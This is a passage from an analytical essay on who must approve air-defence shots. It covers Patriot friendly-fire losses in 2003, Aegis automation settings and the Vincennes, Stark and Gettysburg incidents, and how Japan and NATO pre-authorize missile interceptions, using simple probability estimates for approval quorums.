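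Hawley thinks this was impractical because there is often too little time to act against a ballistic missile, and says it in essence took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more launches in the war, and no more missiles to shoot at.

| Period in 2003 | What had to happen before a launch | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Until the Tornado's loss, 23 March | The crew fired, or let the system fire, under standing rules | 1 |
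| Until the F/A-18's loss, 2 April | Someone also had to return a launcher to ready | 1 |
| After the order that followed | The Air Force had to authorize the specific shot | 0 |

The dates in the table are weak evidence that the stricter rule works. The war's main phase lasted about 30 days, and both shoot-downs happened in the first 14. If each had been equally likely to happen on any day, both would have come that early about 22% of the time by chance. The mechanism is better evidence, because a battery that never fires cannot hit a friendly aircraft. The record doesn't show whether batteries could still have stopped missiles under the rule, because no missile arrived that the Air Force had to approve shooting down.

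By a rough calculation, between three and six of the nine earlier missiles might have gone unanswered under the stricter rule. The calculation assumes a missile with a range of 150 km, which flies for about three minutes. With satellite warning and the same allowances as in the earlier examples, about 70 seconds remain for a decision. About 33 seconds remain if the battery has only its own radar and picks the missile up at 100 km. The calculation also assumes that the battalion must pass the request on and the Air Force must answer, and that each takes 30 seconds on average. Both steps would then be finished in time for 68% of missiles with satellite warning and 30% without it.

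If officers are faster and none takes more than 20 seconds, as naval specialists assumed for a balanced decision-maker in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, two replies always arrive within 70 seconds, and 94% of the time within 33. Hawley's criticism therefore depends on how quickly the controllers answered and whether a line was open. The Defense Science Board describes the links between Patriot and other systems as weak. Crews also wanted to intercept high up because they feared chemical warheads, which cut the time further.

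The standby rule gave the decision to a battalion officer who relied on the same reports as the batteries and could release a shot without intending to. The Air Force rule was stricter, requiring explicit permission to fire, and it gave the decision to controllers with a wider view of the coalition's flights. Such a controller might well have stopped the Tornado shot, given what the British Board thought a fuller air picture would have done. The F/A-18 case is harder to judge, but the Defense Science Board used other sensors to confirm eight of the nine real interceptions, which suggests that those sensors usually detected real missiles. If their data had reached the controller within the minute, the lack of a missile in the data would have been a warning.

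In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Army apparently tolerated the rule. Hawley does not say whether the Air Force has ever delegated the authority in advance for a missile attack.

### Changes to command posts, software and training

The inquiries mostly agreed on the remedies. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and more operator control over major system actions. The Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) had already named training and poor interoperability as possible causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

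Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study how such accidents had come about because operators seemed to place "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team found that operational tests had shown track classification errors for years. Testers tended to dismiss them as training problems that units could fix later, but mostly nobody did. Operator training did not cover the errors, and crews learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own board criticized training that relied on "rote drills", and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control van and the battalion command post.

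The most important change to the chain of approval was a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, which the Army modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, its staff would make the firing decision instead of the two-person crew in the van. More people would take part in the decision, with more information, but Hawley noted that the Army first had to show that the centre's staff could make better decisions quickly enough.

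Crews completed their training for a 2006 test of the new software, which included the centre, without reaching the required performance. Fratricides and the conditions that cause them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, in Hawley's words. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not show whether the centre was a good idea. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

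By 2017 the Army had added oversight to Patriot's chain of approval and accepted that the system can be wrong. Instructors taught trainees to question the software's classifications and used scenarios like those of 2003. Hawley still found the training too short, and crews still changed jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new software continued to produce similar incidents when events did not follow the script. Hawley doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a system for long periods and then intervening within seconds.

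### Ukraine's F-16 in August 2024

Some recent friendly-fire losses did not involve Patriot. Reports blamed another aircraft for the F-15E losses over Kuwait, and on 6 December the US military confirmed that another aircraft had downed the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). The most serious recent suspicion about Patriot concerns Ukraine.

On 26 August 2024 the Ukrainian pilot Oleksii Mes died when his F-16 crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, claimed that a Patriot had shot it down, citing unnamed sources. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defamation, but the air force did not directly deny the claim, and Oleshchuk lost his post within days, Michigan Public (2024) reported. American experts joined the investigation.

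Press reports conflicted from the start. According to The Kyiv Independent (2024), the Telegraph wrote that early findings pointed to a Patriot, while two senior American military officials told the New York Times that this was unlikely. Another suggestion was that debris from a Russian missile had hit the jet.

*WSJ: Ukraine may have shot down its F-16 over summer* (Oliynyk, 2025) summarizes a February 2025 Wall Street Journal column that offered a possible explanation for the suspected shoot-down. The column's sources suspected that the Patriots given to Ukraine were not connected to Link 16, the tactical network that shows the positions of aircraft, ground units and commanders. Dariia Kaleniuk, a Ukrainian campaigner, said that nobody had expected Ukraine to receive F-16s when the first Patriots arrived in 2023, and that nobody fixed the omission after Western governments approved the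 jets. The evidence is thin because it comes from an opinion column with unnamed sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment on how it configures weapons for its partners.

Ukrinform's *SBI investigating circumstances of F-16 crash* reports that Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation ordered 11 forensic examinations, including one of the flight recorder data. In mid-2025 these were still under way and investigators had reached no final conclusion, 112.ua reported. If the column is right, the battery's crew, much like the crew that shot down the Tornado, had a friendly aircraft in range and no shared picture showing where it was. Extra approvers at the battery would not have known its position either, unless one of them was in contact with the controllers directing Mes's flight.

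## Automatic and manual firing on Aegis warships

Aegis can also fire without anyone approving the shot, but a ship's captain has much more precise control over when this may happen than a Patriot crew had in 2003. The Navy designed the system to cover everything "from detection to kill" and to track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). CNAS (2021) traces this kind of automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, which prompted the US military to automate parts of its larger air-defence systems.

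### Settings and doctrine statements

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four settings:

- **Manual:** a person carries out each engagement.
- **Semi-Auto:** the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a launch.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at any track that meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

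Of the four settings, only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer Ramage, showed Scharre all four in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the crew enabling the launchers.

In the earlier sea-skimmer example, the ship must launch within about 79 seconds of detecting the slow missile and within about 27 seconds of detecting the fast one. If a manual shot takes 50 seconds, it is quick enough only for the slow missile. Semi-Auto would take less than 25 seconds, just quick enough for the fast one. But Galluch's crew were expecting the target and had no reason to doubt what it was. Galluch thinks manual control works well against one or two threats. When missiles arrive from several directions while the ship is also fighting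 patrol boats and controlling aircraft, a watch of ten or twelve people can miss some of the missiles.

The captain applies these settings through doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy officer at the Naval War College, describes these as if-then rules about a track's range, bearing, height, course, speed, identity and IFF reply. For example, a rule with invented numbers might have the ship fire on Auto-Special at any object in the air that is within 25 km, flies below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second, is heading for the ship and gives no friendly IFF reply. At the same time, the captain can keep aircraft under Auto SM, so that a person still has to act before the ship fires at one.

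Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis review the likely threats and recommend these rules to the captain, who approves them. This is one of the few stages at which a ship could easily use a quorum, although the Navy leaves the final decision to one person. Only the captain can activate the rules, unless the captain delegates this in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. Once the rules exist, activating them takes seconds.

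When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew tests whether the rules would trigger a launch against any of the ordinary traffic there. The test is safe because of the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware lock with a key. Until someone inserts and turns the key, no voltage reaches the launchers, whatever command the software issues. The tactical action officer turned the key back after each of the demonstration shots Scharre watched. The crew also destroyed a simulated interceptor in flight after an automatic launch.

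The key prevents accidents only if everyone knows which setting is active. If Auto-Special is on and a matching track is already on the screen, turning the key fires a missile. In 2003, returning a Patriot launcher to ready fired a missile in much the same way.

Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine statement active. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators who shared this caution, partly because they did not fully understand how the statements interact, and partly because turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a radar report objects that don't exist or miss ones that do. Montgomery argues that relying on a human check is becoming more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. The fast sea-skimmer supports this argument, since 14 seconds is very little time for a decision. But a captain could cover that missile with a rule as narrow as the invented one above and leave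 the slower decisions to people.

### The people in the room, and the gun that doesn't wait for them

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) describes in unusual detail what a crew said and did before firing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into how the cruiser Vincennes destroyed an airliner. An identification supervisor sent IFF queries and announced what each track appeared to be, while a tactical information coordinator called out ranges and heights. An anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order to engage the target, and a missile supervisor asked for confirmation before pressing a button marked "firing authorize". The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key.

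Rogers had also moved the ship's most experienced air-defence officer to the seat next to his, to coordinate air defence for the whole force, advise him and talk to higher command by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the job, took over as the ship's own air-defence coordinator. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, concluded that this had removed a double check. Rogers also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. The captain still had to turn the key, but much of the work leading up to that was done with a human on the loop.

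All of these people depended on crowded voice circuits. The Navy had reserved one circuit for a handful of coordinators, but other stations joined it that day. It became so overloaded that the crew had to switch to another, and people had trouble passing on information.

The last layer of defence is Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that finds and shoots at incoming objects without further orders when the crew sets it to automatic. It reaches only a kilometre or two. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 km in 5 seconds, and one flying at 800 takes less than 2 seconds. Nobody can usefully approve each burst, so the crew decides earlier, when it chooses the setting. One of the two Phalanx guns on the Vincennes was out of order that day, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

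Other ships have systems that link the gun to the rest of their defences. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines data from the ship's sensors into a single set of tracks. The system either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker and launches decoys. A decoy launched by mistake does little harm, so automating decoy launches is easier to justify than automating the gun.

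Scharre supports automatic ship defence but does not think it justifies every kind of autonomous weapon. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says that sending robots to hunt for targets unsupervised would be like setting an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, pointing it at enemy territory and having the crew leave. A supervised ship is much less risky because people on board can switch off its automatic mode.

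### The Stark, where nobody fired

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The attack was a mistake, and the United States was not at war with Iraq. The Stark did not have Aegis, and its Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire.

A quorum would not have saved the Stark, because the defence failed when nobody acted in time. An automatic setting might have helped. The Exocets skimmed the sea at about 300 metres per second, so they would have met the conditions of the invented rule. The jet that launched them would not have met those conditions if it stayed above 50 metres. A crew that hesitates to fire at an aircraft from a non-enemy country can still let a gun fire automatically at anything that behaves like an anti-ship missile.

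The Navy's response changed how its captains treated aircraft as well as missiles. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that revised rules of engagement told commanders "they do not have to be shot at before responding". A notice in September 1987 warned pilots over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and identify themselves when asked. The new rules made ships less likely to wait too long but more likely to fire at the wrong aircraft. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons for the decision on the Vincennes, which came less than 14 months after that attack.

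### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The investigators reconstructed the last seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the testimony of the crew. In UTC, which was three and a half hours behind Iranian time:

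- **06:47:** the airliner takes off 27 minutes late from an airport that civil and military aircraft share. The ship's radar detects it 87 km away, and an operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy".
- **06:48:** the identification supervisor checks a list of airline flights.
- **06:49:** the ship begins radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later also on the civil one.
- **06:50:** the supervisor reports an IFF code that the Navy associates with Iran's F-14 fighters. The force air-defence officer tells the task force commander that an F-14 is approaching.
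- **06:51:** with the aircraft 52 km away, the Vincennes says that it intends to fire at 37 km and asks the commander to concur. The commander agrees but wants another warning first. An officer in the combat information centre jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement.
- **06:52:** the aircraft passes the 37 km mark, and Rogers holds fire.
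- **06:53:** the frigate Sides broadcasts the last warning on the civil distress frequency. On the Vincennes, an operator reports that the aircraft is losing height.
- **06:54:** Rogers turns the key with the aircraft about 19 km away. Two missiles leave the ship, and the first hits at 15 km. The airliner is at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

The radar and computer had tracked the airliner correctly throughout, recording a steady climb and the civil IFF code that air traffic control had assigned. The false F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's console kept sending IFF queries toward the airport for about 90 seconds after the airliner had left it, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

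The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator called out falling altitudes at every gap in the voice traffic, eventually shouting them. The tapes contradict these reports. The coordinator may have read the range, which was falling, as the altitude. A team of Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously adjust what they see to fit. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all concluded this independently. The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without looking at the console on the desk, which showed the aircraft climbing. The big shared screens did not show altitude.

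In this case the display was correct, and the shared error spread by voice. This error still counts toward c, the chance that everyone is misled at once, in the formula for mistaken approvals. Several people took part in the decision to fire, including the captain, the air-defence officer, the coordinator, the missile supervisor and the task force commander, but their agreement was little stronger as evidence than the first operator's report.

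#### What the task force commander could add

The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was aboard a ship docked in Bahrain. He had no usable live data link to the Vincennes and, according to the Department of Defense, could not verify its report in the time available. He agreed on the grounds that the Vincennes had identified an F-14, that the aircraft was inbound and that the Vincennes was to warn it. The first two claims came from the ship asking for approval. The staff's operations office had a list of airline flights, but nobody had plotted the routes in the room where Less was working.

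That morning, the Vincennes asked for permission to fire on the gunboats at 06:39 and received it at 06:41, after Less had asked whether the boats were leaving. Less's agreement to engage the aircraft is recorded in the same minute as the request. Some of the timings are estimates, but one to two minutes is a plausible range for approval from a higher command already in contact with the ship, which is too slow for most sea-skimming missiles.

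There was enough time for several people to approve firing on this aircraft. Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding. If officers take 30 seconds on average to answer, at least three of five asked at once would almost certainly reply in that time, and three asked in turn would all reply in 98% of cases. Crist argued that the real decision took less than a minute because Rogers was absorbed in the gun battle until the aircraft was within ten nautical miles. But the gun battle limited only Rogers's attention, and another approver with nothing else to do could have used the full three minutes and 40 seconds.

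The Sides was well placed to provide that approver. It was about 33 km away and had its own radar. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it posed no threat because of its path, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. Two of the crew took it for a regular civilian flight, although the officer they say they told does not remember being told. The published timeline records no message about any of this to the Vincennes, which had taken tactical control of the Sides at 06:51. Nobody asked for the captain's judgement, which was a second opinion based on a separate radar, although it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner and partly concerned the danger to the Sides itself.

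#### Whether better information would have changed the decision

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors influenced the decision to fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had had only the computer's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer. Crowe considered both errors secondary because an unidentified aircraft was flying toward a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings, so Rogers would have had to treat it as hostile even without the F-14 label. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe on the censure and had it withdrawn.

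Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers had planned to fire at 37 km but waited because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from the aircraft, so contrary evidence did affect his decision. Crowe was also not a neutral judge of the errors, because he had repeated some of them in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first said that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

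The aircraft's failure to respond to warnings was also weak evidence. Some warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the crew of Flight 655 was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the civil distress frequency.

How long Rogers could wait depended on what the aircraft was carrying. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two nautical miles to attack, leaving Rogers more than another minute. But Rogers believed an F-14 could carry Iran's Maverick missiles, which had a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the aircraft was already closer than that. Misidentifying an aircraft can therefore reduce the time available to correct the mistake.

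Scharre argues that more automation might have helped because a well-written doctrine statement would not have fired at Flight 655. (He also says that an F-14 took off shortly before or after the airliner and that the crew confused the two tracks. The official timeline doesn't support this, since the next aircraft took off about seven minutes later, at almost the same time as the missiles launched.) The invented rule would have spared the airliner, which was flying at about 200 metres per second and nearly 4,000 metres up. But Rogers feared it was a fighter, and a rule that covers attacking fighters has to include those heights and speeds. Fogarty noted that Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil IFF codes and flew along airline routes. A captain who spares everything that looks like an airliner must either accept that a disguised fighter could get through or leave those cases to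 people with better information.

Many of Fogarty's recommendations were about that information, including showing altitude on the large screens, making IFF queries follow the selected aircraft, and training crews with target drones that fly like airliners. Fogarty also wanted flights to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because crews would be unlikely to see an aircraft that high as a threat. Airlines and governments could have taken weeks to discuss this change. Ships in the Gulf had received the task force's first airline timetable only five days before the shoot-down, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area every week.

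### The Gettysburg

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship in the nearly 30 years since the Vincennes incident. That record ended in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group, which the Houthis had attacked with drones and missiles that night.

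According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg began firing at 23:25 UTC on 21 December. Within about a minute it had launched an interceptor at each of two friendly jets, which the ship's crew had mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the interceptor hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

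Almost everything that should have identified the jets was faulty or missing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated IFF failures, losses of the Link 16 data network, radar trouble on the early-warning aircraft overhead, and reduced coverage from the ship's own radar while a helicopter landed. The watch team did not know the IFF had failed, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that the jets might not be friendly. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had tagged the two jets "unknown".

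Part of the problem began before the flight. The Gettysburg took no part in planning the American strikes on Yemen that day. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, the ship's captain was surprised and called superiors to raise concerns. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Commanders had time to improve training and planning, and the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, later admitted failing to assess the accumulated risk.

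Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that it was wrong given all the information available. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the team "was unable to help him regain it". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a decision is wrong. On the Vincennes, an officer had suggested once that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain had acknowledged this with a raised hand. A quorum on the Gettysburg would have required others to agree explicitly, which might have made an objection more likely. But with the IFF faulty and the friendly jets tagged "unknown", most of those asked would have had little reason to object.

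The carrier's staff had the power to stop the shooting. The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on tracks that the Gettysburg had labelled as missiles, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. According to The War Zone, the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

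An order would have had to arrive within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second, or slightly later to destroy the second interceptor in flight. The five-minute delay is far longer than ordinary hesitation would explain. In a simple model where an officer takes 30 seconds on average to respond, the chance of no response after five minutes is about 1 in 22,000. The model leaves out the possibility that an officer does not yet believe the report or thinks someone else will act. The public version of the investigation has many deletions and does not show which of these happened.

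The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It later found the IFF fault in other ships and spent more than $55 million fixing problems with Aegis.

### Ships that defended themselves in the Red Sea

Aegis ships also fired correctly many times in the same campaign. The investigation counted more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on American naval forces between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, and none is known to have hit a US warship. On the night of the incident, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Two of the six objects it is known to have fired at that night were friendly jets, a far larger share than over the whole campaign.

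These successes are weak evidence for any particular number of approvers, because the Navy's summaries do not give the time from detection to launch, the Aegis setting or how many people took part in each decision. The successes also came mostly against real attacks, when a crew that wrongly treats everything as hostile would still score a hit. The simulator times suggest that one captain with a practised crew can approve a shot at a subsonic missile in time without Auto-Special. A second approver on the ship would probably also have time to respond in the 66 seconds available against the slow sea-skimmer, but a commander elsewhere who takes one to two minutes to reply usually would not.

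The invented rule about low, fast objects might have kept an automatic system from firing at the jets in the Gettysburg incident. A jet approaching a carrier to land flies far below 250 metres per second, so it would not have met the speed condition even without an IFF reply. This assumes that the ship's radar measured the jets' speed and height correctly after the period of reduced coverage, and the published accounts don't give those measurements.

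The rule would also have missed some of the weapons the Houthis used, such as slow drones and ballistic missiles that come in from above. In April 2025 the Truman turned sharply to avoid a ballistic missile, and a fighter that sailors were towing in the hangar rolled overboard. Fleet Forces Command blames a failure of the jet's brakes, made worse by poor communication between the bridge, flight deck control and hangar control. The sailors moving the jet needed a warning about the turn, although the ship could make it without anyone's permission.

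## Permission given in advance by governments and alliances

Aegis captains approve their firing rules months before a deployment, when the officers who advise them have plenty of time to argue. Governments and alliances also give permission in advance, through laws, orders and agreed procedures. The ministers and ambassadors who approve these are even less likely than a ship's officers to agree on a shot in the last minute.

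### The terms of a permission

Whoever writes a pre-authorization has to decide who may fire, at what, where, with which weapons and for how long, as well as who can withdraw the permission and who reviews each use of it. If they leave one of these questions open, the crew may have to answer it in the seconds before a shot.

Japan's defence minister issued an order of this kind on 29 May 2023. North Korea had announced danger zones at sea for a "satellite" launch between 31 May and 11 June, and the Japanese government expected the launcher to be a ballistic missile. The table is based on the summary in Japan's Ministry of Defense's *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の実施に関する自衛隊行動命令について* (2023).

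| Term | Japan's order of 29 May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Who may fire | A joint task force of destroyers, Patriot units and supporting units, under the head of the Air Defense Command |
| At what | Ballistic missiles and similar objects that seem to come from North Korea, once Japan's missile-defence system has confirmed that they will fall on Japanese territory |
| Where | Above Japan and the high seas around it, with the ships in the East China Sea and the Patriots at Naha and on Miyakojima, Ishigaki and Yonaguni |
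| With which weapons | SM-3 interceptors from the ships and PAC-3 interceptors from the Patriot units |
| For how long | Until 11 June, unless a further order changes this |
| Who may revoke it | Presumably the minister, through a further order |
| Who reviews each use | The summary names no reviewer, but units must immediately gather information on where the object came down |

The minister issued the order at least 24 hours before the launch period opened. In that time, a committee that spent 20 minutes on each of the seven terms could have reviewed them all ten times, but it could not approve a shot at a missile with only 14 seconds to decide.

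How the permission defines a target probably matters most. A crew can apply the condition that an object will fall on Japan, because computers can predict the point of impact once the engines have stopped. A vaguer condition, such as "appears hostile", would leave the judgement to the crew. But even a precise condition depends on the software that applies it. Japan's law doesn't let forces destroy aircraft under an order given in advance, but this doesn't protect an aircraft that the software has mislabelled as a missile, as Patriot's software did in 2003. A group that approves the target condition can ask for the system's error rate or require that a second sensor agree.

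Choosing locations for the order involved local governments as well as the armed forces. The Patriot site on Ishigaki depended on talks with local governments, and units were to deploy first where these talks had finished.

An end date on a permission works even when communications fail. If a battery loses its link to headquarters, an order to stop can't reach the crew, but they still know when their permission ends. A shorter period limits the damage from a badly written permission, but it requires more renewals, and the defence has a gap if the approvers fail to renew in time.

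Withdrawing a permission should usually take fewer people than granting it. Suppose a friendly aircraft strays into an area where the crew may fire, and all five members of a committee receive the alarm 15 seconds before the last chance to stop the shot. If three of the five must agree to suspend the permission, and each takes 30 seconds on average to answer, they have a 31% chance of suspending it in time. If any one of them can suspend it, the chance is 92%. But one person can then mistakenly stop the crew from firing. If each member has a 1% chance of doing so during a raid, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. One compromise is to let a single member suspend the permission for a few minutes but require the group's agreement to cancel it altogether.

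### Japan's two routes

The legal basis for the 2023 order dates from July 2005, when Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the law on the country's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF). Yoshinori Ono, then head of the Defense Agency, said that Japan had to shoot down an incoming missile "before responding with defense mobilization", according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Defense chief given intercept role* (2005). Mobilization in principle requires the Diet's prior approval, and a missile can land before the government has established whether the country is under attack.

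The amendment became Article 82-3 of the law. A chapter of the 2019 defence white paper, Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Framework for Activities of the SDF and Others*, describes two routes to an order:

- **With the prime minister's approval (paragraph 1):** the government thinks a missile may fly toward Japan. The defence minister obtains the prime minister's approval, in the form of a Cabinet decision, and orders the forces to destroy the missile once it is on its way.
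- **Under a standing procedure (paragraph 3):** the government does not expect a missile to fly toward Japan, but the situation could change so quickly that the minister "may not have enough time to get approval by the Prime Minister". The minister therefore writes an emergency procedure in peacetime and has it approved. Under that procedure the minister can order forces to destroy missiles "in advance for a certain period of time".

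The Japan Times Weekly's summary of the second route, interception without approval from the prime minister and the Cabinet, applies only to the individual order. The prime minister has to approve the procedure behind it, and the white paper dates the Cabinet's approval to 2007. The defence minister then sets details such as the dates and the units. Unless a later Cabinet revised the procedure, the Cabinet could not have taken North Korea's 2023 launch into account, so the defence minister's order was the main chance to fit the permission to the circumstances.

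Both routes let the government decide before a launch, and neither requires it to approve each interceptor. The second route is meant for surprises, and the white paper gives the example of a launch without warning. The minister used it in 2023 even though North Korea had announced its launch dates, probably because of the rocket's expected course. The danger zones were in the Yellow Sea, the East China Sea and the Pacific east of the Philippines, so the rocket would reach Japanese territory only if something went wrong. The order refers to a sudden change in which a missile comes toward Japan.

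The government had been preparing for more than five weeks. On 19 April North Korea announced that it had completed its first military reconnaissance satellite. Three days later, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *弾道ミサイル等に対する破壊措置の準備に関する自衛隊一般命令について* (2023), the minister told the forces to prepare for a possible order, including by moving Patriot units to Okinawa and deploying ships with SM-3 interceptors. Like commit authority in American doctrine, the preparation order put forces in place without permitting anyone to fire.

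After a missile is launched, the warning has to pass through several organisations. Jiji Press' *日本領域落下恐れなら破壊措置 米国向けミサイルも撃墜可能* describes how American satellites detect the launch and the data reach the Defense Ministry through the headquarters of US forces in Japan, among other routes. Japanese radars and Aegis ships then track the missile. In the earlier estimate, a missile with a range of 1,000 km leaves about five minutes and 45 seconds for a decision when satellites give warning. A prime minister near a telephone might be able to decide in that time, but an aide who needs a minute per call could reach only five members of the Cabinet.

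Japan uses telephone approval for slower emergencies. Under Cabinet decisions of May 2015, the prime minister can get ministers' consent by telephone and later inform any who could not be reached. The white paper lists three uses: foreign warships in Japanese waters, armed groups landing on remote islands, and attacks on Japanese merchant ships. In effect, the Cabinet accepted a smaller quorum so that it could act sooner, but this procedure would still be too slow for most missiles.

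In Japan, the prime minister's role after a launch can be quite limited. *Instructions by the Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025) lists three instructions given after a suspected North Korean launch on 7 November 2025. They told officials to gather information and inform the public, ensure the safety of ships and aircraft, and prepare for contingencies. None concerns firing. This fits a system in which permission to fire is already in place, but the instructions would look the same if the missile never threatened Japan.

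The 2023 order does not permit the task force to hit a missile that crosses Japan on its way to an American base elsewhere, because the missile would not fall on Japanese territory. Jiji's headline states that Japan can also shoot down missiles bound for the United States. According to the white paper, this requires a different legal basis, a defence operation in response to an attack that threatens Japan's own survival. Such an operation normally needs the Diet's approval first, whereas for missile destruction under Article 82-3 the Diet only receives a report. The Ministry of Defense's *自衛隊の行動に関する枠組み* accordingly groups missile destruction with public-order duties such as maritime security and disaster relief.

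The Diet hears about a shot only after it has happened, but according to the white paper, the Cabinet's approval, the minister's orders and the report to the Diet together still preserve civilian control. This is a reasonable argument for a missile that is about to hit a Japanese city, since no member of the Diet is likely to want a debate first. It would be much weaker if the target condition were broad enough to include objects that might be harmless.

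### Why NATO agrees its rules first

NATO has a harder problem, because the North Atlantic Council decides by consensus and all 32 governments have to consent. If each ambassador needed five minutes on average to get an answer from home, the chance that all 32 would have one within ten minutes would be about 1%.

Governments could shorten the wait by each keeping an officer on permanent duty with the power to approve or refuse. If those officers took 30 seconds on average, all 32 officers would almost certainly reply within ten minutes. But each would still have a veto. If each had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing permission to fire at a genuine threat, at least one would refuse 48% of the time, and the defence would not fire.

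In a 2012 fact sheet, NATO said planning was crucial because missile engagements last only "a matter of minutes, sometimes of seconds". By then the Allies had agreed the rules for operating their first, interim missile defence. Consensus works much better for setting rules than for approving a shot, because a government can propose new wording for a rule it objects to but can only block a shot or give way.

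The Allies also had to agree beforehand because they share the equipment. NATO's *Ballistic missile defence* (2026) lists a command centre at Ramstein in Germany, an American radar in Türkiye, American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland, and four American Aegis ships based in Spain. Several governments may therefore be involved in a single interception, and without agreed rules they would have to work out, while the missile was in flight, whose consent they needed. A committee under the Council oversees the political side of the programme, and the military authorities write the doctrine and plan the operations.

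### The interception of 4 March 2026

On the fifth day of the war with Iran, an Iranian ballistic missile flew toward Türkiye. Colonel Martin O'Donnell, the spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters, described the response the next day. His statement, O'Donnell's *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026), together with the Council's own account, gives this order of events:

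1. On 4 March, NATO personnel identify the missile, confirm its trajectory, alert missile defences on land and at sea, and launch an interceptor. All this takes less than ten minutes, and the interceptor destroys the missile.
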